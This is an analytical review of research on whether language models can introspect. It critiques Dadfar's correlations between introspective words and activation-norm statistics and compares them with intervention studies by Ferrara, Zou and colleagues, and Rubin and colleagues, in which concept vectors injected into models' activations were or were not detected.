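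Dadfar also rejected a result that length had produced. "Resonance" correlated at 0.45 with medium-frequency changes in the norm, but the correlation fell to −0.04 after Dadfar divided the statistic by the number of tokens. With the same correction, "mirror" and "expand" still had correlations of 0.60 and 0.59, while ten common words such as "the" all had correlations below 0.13. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the "mirror" and "expand" results.

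Dadfar also steered Llama during self-examination. The steering direction was the difference between the hidden state at the word "glint" in self-examinations and the hidden state at the same word in descriptions of a lake at sunrise. Adding this direction to the 70B model's activations raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6. When the prompt told the model that it was only matching statistical patterns, steering raised the number from 10.5 to 13.6. In a smaller Llama model, five random directions produced third-person analysis instead of first-person description.

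This is an effect test, so it shows that the direction influences the model's vocabulary but not that the vocabulary is accurate. The edit was also large, with a length of 2.6. At the same layer, the largest norms in Llama's texts about electrical surges averaged about 3.0.

Steering also produced a new pairing between "shimmer" words and variability in the norm. Over 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs, increases in the two correlated at 0.36. Dadfar argues that this completes a causal chain from steering to variability to vocabulary, but steering could have changed the variability and the vocabulary separately.

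Dadfar limits the paper's conclusion to suitable conditions and explicitly leaves open whether anything resembling awareness or understanding is involved.

### Similar sizes and similar states

Dadfar describes the activation vectors at successive tokens as more "self-similar" in runs with high autocorrelation. But this autocorrelation is computed only from the vectors' lengths, so it can be high even when successive vectors point in very different directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 2), (−3, 0) and (0, −4) have norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their autocorrelation is +1, although each vector is at right angles to the next (cosine 0).

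Dadfar could test the claim about similarity by comparing the cosine between successive states with the cosine between random pairs of states. But the cosine would still be an odd measure of looping, because both statistics compare each token only with its neighbour, while a looping process returns to an earlier state after some interval, perhaps 50 tokens. A better measure would look for states that closely match much earlier ones.

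### Length and the word "pull"

Longer runs contain more words of every kind. Dadfar still correlated raw counts, arguing that length is a result of introspection and not a confound. On this view, a model that examines itself more deeply writes more and uses more introspective words, so correcting for length would remove part of the real effect.

The argument holds only if longer runs involve deeper self-examination, which is part of what the study was meant to find out. A run could also be long because the model wrote out every observation instead of summarising them in blocks. Even if introspection makes runs longer, a raw count can't show whether a model writes "loop" more often because of its current state or simply because it writes more. Dadfar avoided this problem elsewhere by using words per 1,000 characters in the steering experiment and by controlling for length in the "surge" descriptions,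 where the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

The partial correlation shows how much of a correlation remains once length is held fixed. With $x$ for the word count, $y$ for the statistic and $L$ for length,

$$r_{xy\cdot L}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xL}\,r_{yL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xL}^2)(1-r_{yL}^2)}}.$$

If length correlated at 0.60 with both "loop" and autocorrelation, controlling for length would reduce the 0.44 correlation between them to 0.13. But the published control words suggest that length is less strongly related to autocorrelation. "The" is a reasonable stand-in for length, and its correlation with autocorrelation was below 0.32. Even if length correlated at 0.32 with autocorrelation and 0.70 with "loop", a correlation of 0.32 would remain after controlling for length. So the published figures don't support the view that length fully explains the correlation between "loop" and autocorrelation.

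"Pull" is harder to dismiss, because its correlation with autocorrelation was 0.40, and 50 runs are far too few to distinguish that from the 0.44 for "loop" words. Dadfar discounts "pull" as a word from the prompt that tracks output dynamics "by design". But this is a reason for concern, because "pull" often just labels an entry. If the number of labels predicts autocorrelation almost as well as the number of "loop" words does, the layout of the text may explain both correlations.

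Layout could do this in a simple case. Suppose every entry begins with a number whose token has a norm of 10, and all other tokens have a norm of 12. For a long list of entries with $p$ tokens each, the autocorrelation is $-1/(p-1)$, which is −1 for two-token entries, −0.2 for six-token entries and −0.05 for 21-token entries. Longer entries therefore raise the statistic regardless of their topic, and they have more room for words like "loop".

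Common words also affected more than one statistic. Of the 50 tests with control words, 16 were significant at the 5% level. Dadfar attributes this cluster to one statistic that depends on length, but with ten control words, that statistic can account for at most ten of the 16, so at least six involved other statistics.

Dadfar's main answer to the objection about length is that the descriptive texts were longer and still showed no correlation. But a correlation caused by length depends on how much length varies between texts, not on its average. If all 25 descriptions were 2,000 words long, length couldn't produce a correlation among them, even if it strongly affected the self-examinations.

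*Replication Data* (2026), a public dataset from an attempt to repeat the study, reports in its description that the correspondence does not hold after a correction for length or in a test across models. The models did fall into cycles and use fewer different words as they went on, but the description attributes this to writing at length, not to self-examination. It gives no figures for each pairing, so readers can't tell whether the "mirror" result, which had held after Dadfar's own correction, failed for the same reason as "loop".

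### Comparing the two conditions directly

Dadfar's case rests on a contrast between self-examination and description. A significant correlation in one condition and a non-significant one in the other is not enough to establish it, because the two correlations may not differ significantly from each other. Fisher's z tests the difference:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{artanh} r_1-\operatorname{artanh} r_2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}}.$$

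The results below are calculations from the published correlations, not tests that Dadfar reported.

| Word family | Self-examination | Description | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loop" | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| "Mirror" | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.16 | 0.002 |
| "Expand" | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.11 | 0.002 |
| "Resonance" | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The paper's leading example is therefore its weakest. The "loop" correlation in descriptions has a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.44, and the upper end just reaches the value found in self-examination. With only 25 texts, a true correlation of 0.44 would fail to reach significance about 40% of the time. The study was too small to establish a difference between the two conditions for "loop", though one may exist.

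The contrasts for "mirror" and "expand" are much stronger, and both would remain significant after correction for four comparisons. The result for "mirror" is more secure. Its rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, is 0.57 in self-examination, compared with 0.30 for "expand". The calculation treats the 25 descriptions as independent, but they are five texts on each of five subjects, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

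### How the pairs were chosen

Dadfar says the pairings followed from the words' meanings and that an earlier study of other models had identified the vocabulary before anyone recorded activations. None of the pairings was preregistered. Judging by the word's meaning, "loop" is a plausible match for autocorrelation, though the match seems weaker given what the statistic measures. The pairing of "mirror" with slow rises and falls in the norm is less obvious.

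Dadfar corrected for nine tests, but five Llama word families and six statistics make 30 possible pairs. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 would require a p-value below 0.0017. "Loop" would not pass, with a reported value of 0.002. "Mirror" and "expand" have values below 0.0001, so they would pass even with several hundred pairs.

Qwen also used "loop", "surge" and "shimmer", but none of its reported pairings involve these words. Dadfar takes this as evidence that each model develops its own vocabulary for its own dynamics. If "loop" had tracked autocorrelation in both models, that would have counted as support too, so the claim is hard to refute. The remedy is to specify the "mirror" pairing, the layer and the length correction before collecting 50 new Qwen runs.

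### Repetition as a rival explanation

Asking a model for 1,000 observations on one question encourages repetition, which can shift norm autocorrelation in either direction. Repetition can also lead the model to use words like "loop" without any introspection, because its own output is part of its input. After writing nearly the same sentence 40 times, the model can describe a loop by reading the text, as could a person who saw only the text.

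Dadfar partly addressed this problem in the steering experiment by excluding nine of the 50 steered runs because long repetitive loops had inflated their word counts. Repetition could also inflate the counts in the unsteered runs used for the correlations, but the paper describes no such exclusion for them. Comparing runs with similar repetition rates would test whether repetition explains the correlations.

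Repetition might explain the Qwen results too. If a block of text about mirrors recurs every 100 tokens, the norm will rise and fall at the same interval, and the count of "mirror" words will grow with each copy. However, Qwen's descriptions showed no correlation, even though some of them were probably repetitive too. They averaged 206 "mirror" words each, compared with 71 in the self-examinations.

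The descriptions also differ from the self-examinations in format, since they are not lists of 1,000 numbered observations. Dadfar had devised a better control for the earlier behavioural study, asking models for 1,500 numbered observations of a forest at dawn. The models used none of the introspective vocabulary, but they were closed, so Dadfar couldn't record their activations. Asking Llama and Qwen for 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster or a lake would change the subject while keeping the format.

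### Testing the correspondence within a run

As a stronger test, Dadfar proposes checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the parts of a run where "loop" appears. This comparison holds constant anything that differs only between runs, such as total length or a consistent layout. It would also better fit the claim that words track the activity occurring as the model writes them.

A researcher could cut each run into windows of perhaps 200 tokens and compare windows with and without "loop" words, matching them for position, entry length and repetition. The comparison should exclude the "loop" tokens, because their own norms could affect the statistic. The researcher could also examine the window just before the word. If the state leads to the report, the statistic should rise before the model writes "loop". A rise only afterwards would suggest that writing about loops changes the activations,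 much as writing about surges seems to.

A positive result would still be only a correlation. The preceding sentence could affect both the word and the norm, and nobody knows what state "loop" would have to describe to be accurate.

### Attention entropy and questions about the self

An exploratory blog post used attention entropy to study questions about the self. It compared prompts such as "Who are you?" with factual ones such as "What is photosynthesis?" using a "Role-Focus Coefficient" for each layer:

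$$\mathrm{RFC}(\ell)=1-\frac{H_{\text{self}}(\ell)}{H_{\text{neutral}}(\ell)}.$$

A positive value means attention is more concentrated for questions about the self. The post compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average coefficient fell by 0.023 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.093 in Mistral 7B, and rose by 0.048 in Qwen 2.5 7B. One suggested explanation was that training mostly on English leads models to process questions about themselves more like factual questions.

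The comparison lacks controls for length and attention sinks. Suppose the question about the self has four tokens and the factual one has six. For heads that always attend evenly, the average entropies are 0.79 and 1.10, so the coefficient is 0.28 even though focus does not differ. Using the same prompts before and after tuning removes some of this error but does not control for changes in the sink. If tuning raises the share of attention on the first token from 50% to 90% and the rest stays evenly spread, the coefficient at the last token falls by about 0.07, from 0.171 to 0.105. This fall is within the reported range, although nothing specific to self-reference has changed.

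The sample was also small, with 30 prompts per category for two models and 20 for Qwen. A comparison of three models can't separate the effect of the training text's language from the effects of everything else that differs between them. The post calls its evidence suggestive. Its proposed next steps, matching prompts for token position and intervening on attention heads, are the right ones.

### Asking about a change that did or did not happen

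In these correlational studies, nobody knows what a correct self-report would be. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, therefore altered models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Ferrara gave ordinary test questions to eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, altered part of each model's activity on some runs, and also ran "sham" trials that followed the same procedure but changed nothing.

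Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of its readable answers after a real intervention, which would look like excellent detection without the sham comparison. But it also reported a change in 90% of its readable answers after a sham. Qwen 2.5 7B never reported a change in either case. Neither model's answers were useful for telling real interventions from shams.

Across 11,216 matched pairs from these two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. Because failing to find a clear effect does not prove there is none, Ferrara used an equivalence test to determine how large an effect the data still allow. It put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. Results for the other six models rest on far fewer pairs, but none distinguished interventions from shams.

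A null result could mean that the test could not detect success, so Ferrara also built a positive control by training a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to report interventions, using 400 random directions. It answered correctly on all 100 new directions and all 100 shams. Dadfar's design has no equivalent control because nobody has a model that is known to be describing its own activations when it says "loop".

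Ferrara added two controls for easier ways to succeed. A random change with the same effect on the output tests whether the model detects a particular intervention or only general disturbance. A separate copy of the model, which sees only the text, tests whether the visible output reveals the answer. Ferrara matched the random change's effect closely only for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Mistral, the effect was about 40% too strong, and for the other models Ferrara used a random change of fixed length.

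Qwen always answered that nothing had changed. The one sign of a response in its reports was its stated confidence, which averaged 0.62 after interventions and 0.86 after shams (AUROC 0.647). This was the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. The lower confidence may also be a general effect of disruption, and it does not require the model to represent the change.

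The positive control is limited because the trained copy may have learned to detect a more conspicuous change than the one used to test the other models. The control's interventions replaced the vectors of the first three tokens, which usually include the attention sink, while the tests at varying strengths scaled activations up or down. The pooled estimate was slightly above chance when unreadable answers were dropped and clearly below chance when they were counted as showing no evidence of detection, but neither method gave a positive result.

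Making a model larger may not be enough to fix this failure. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models sometimes detected concepts that researchers had added to their activations. The much larger Llama model succeeded in none of 400 trials and gave no false alarms in 80 controls.

### Asking where the change was

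Models do better when asked where a change occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled words and sometimes added a vector for an unrelated concept to the hidden state at one of them. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none". The text was the same whether or not a vector was added, and the team scored only the first token of the answer.

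Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. In trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two later "router" heads affected which position it chose. To test this, the team replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The model's answer matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

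They assess their results against four criteria for introspection from the earlier Anthropic work. The table compares their evidence with what Dadfar's design can provide.

| Criterion | Zou and colleagues' evidence | Dadfar's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is correct | The team knows which position it changed | No independent fact shows whether "loop" is correct |
| Grounding: changing the state changes the report | Moving the injection moves the answer | Steering changes the vocabulary, but nobody knows which word should result |
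| Internality: the model does not infer the state from its output | The model has written nothing before it answers | The model can read thousands of its own earlier words |
| Metacognitive representation: the report uses a representation of the state and is not a direct translation of it | Gate heads can suppress a report even when router heads supply a position | Not tested |

Zou and colleagues call their evidence for the fourth criterion indirect. A separate control on reporting shows that the injected vector doesn't just make the model output a label, but a fairly simple anomaly detector could also have one part that controls whether it responds and another that finds the location. They accept that anomaly detection may be the first stage of the process and argue that this is compatible with introspection.

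Two of Zou and colleagues' controls test simpler explanations. When they replaced a word in the text with the concept word, without editing any activations, models named its position in only 1% to 11% of trials. When they used random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, models answered correctly in at most 7% of trials. They conclude that the models respond to the kind of change, not merely to its size.

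That conclusion is less secure than it looks from the figures. The team tested a large vocabulary, retested the best 3,000 words and kept the 300 that models located most accurately, but they did not screen the random vectors this way. The best 300 of several thousand random vectors might also work well. A fairer comparison would use unselected concepts, or select both kinds of vector by the same procedure and test them on new words.

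### Why the intervention studies disagree

The layer and strength of an intervention make a large difference to the results. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, the first layer, and 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6 with the same relative strength. Guessing would give 11.1%.

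Zou and colleagues also got their best results at layers 0 and 3, whereas Ferrara tested layers 8 to 31. The successful studies used vectors three to six times as long as the ones they altered. Their results may therefore show that a model can detect a very large change made early enough for many later layers to respond, which is very different from observing its ordinary processing. Ferrara's results don't rule out detection of such changes.

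Rubin and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Activations can carry some information about the change even in an untrained network. When the weights were random, the classifier reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

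Ferrara concludes that the null result reflects a failure between the internal state and the report, because classifiers could detect the interventions from the activations with accuracies of 95.8% in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. This explanation is reasonable, but a detectable trace doesn't imply that the model represents its own state and merely fails to express it. A successful report doesn't imply that the model represents its own state either, since it may only have learned to read an easy signal.

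Researchers can also set an internal quantity through training instead of inserting an artificial vector while the model runs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. When asked in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without this training gave answers unrelated to those weights, so the trained models couldn't have relied on common sense. But training may also have stored facts about the models' new preferences, and a model could report accurately by retrieving those facts, without monitoring its decisions as it made them.
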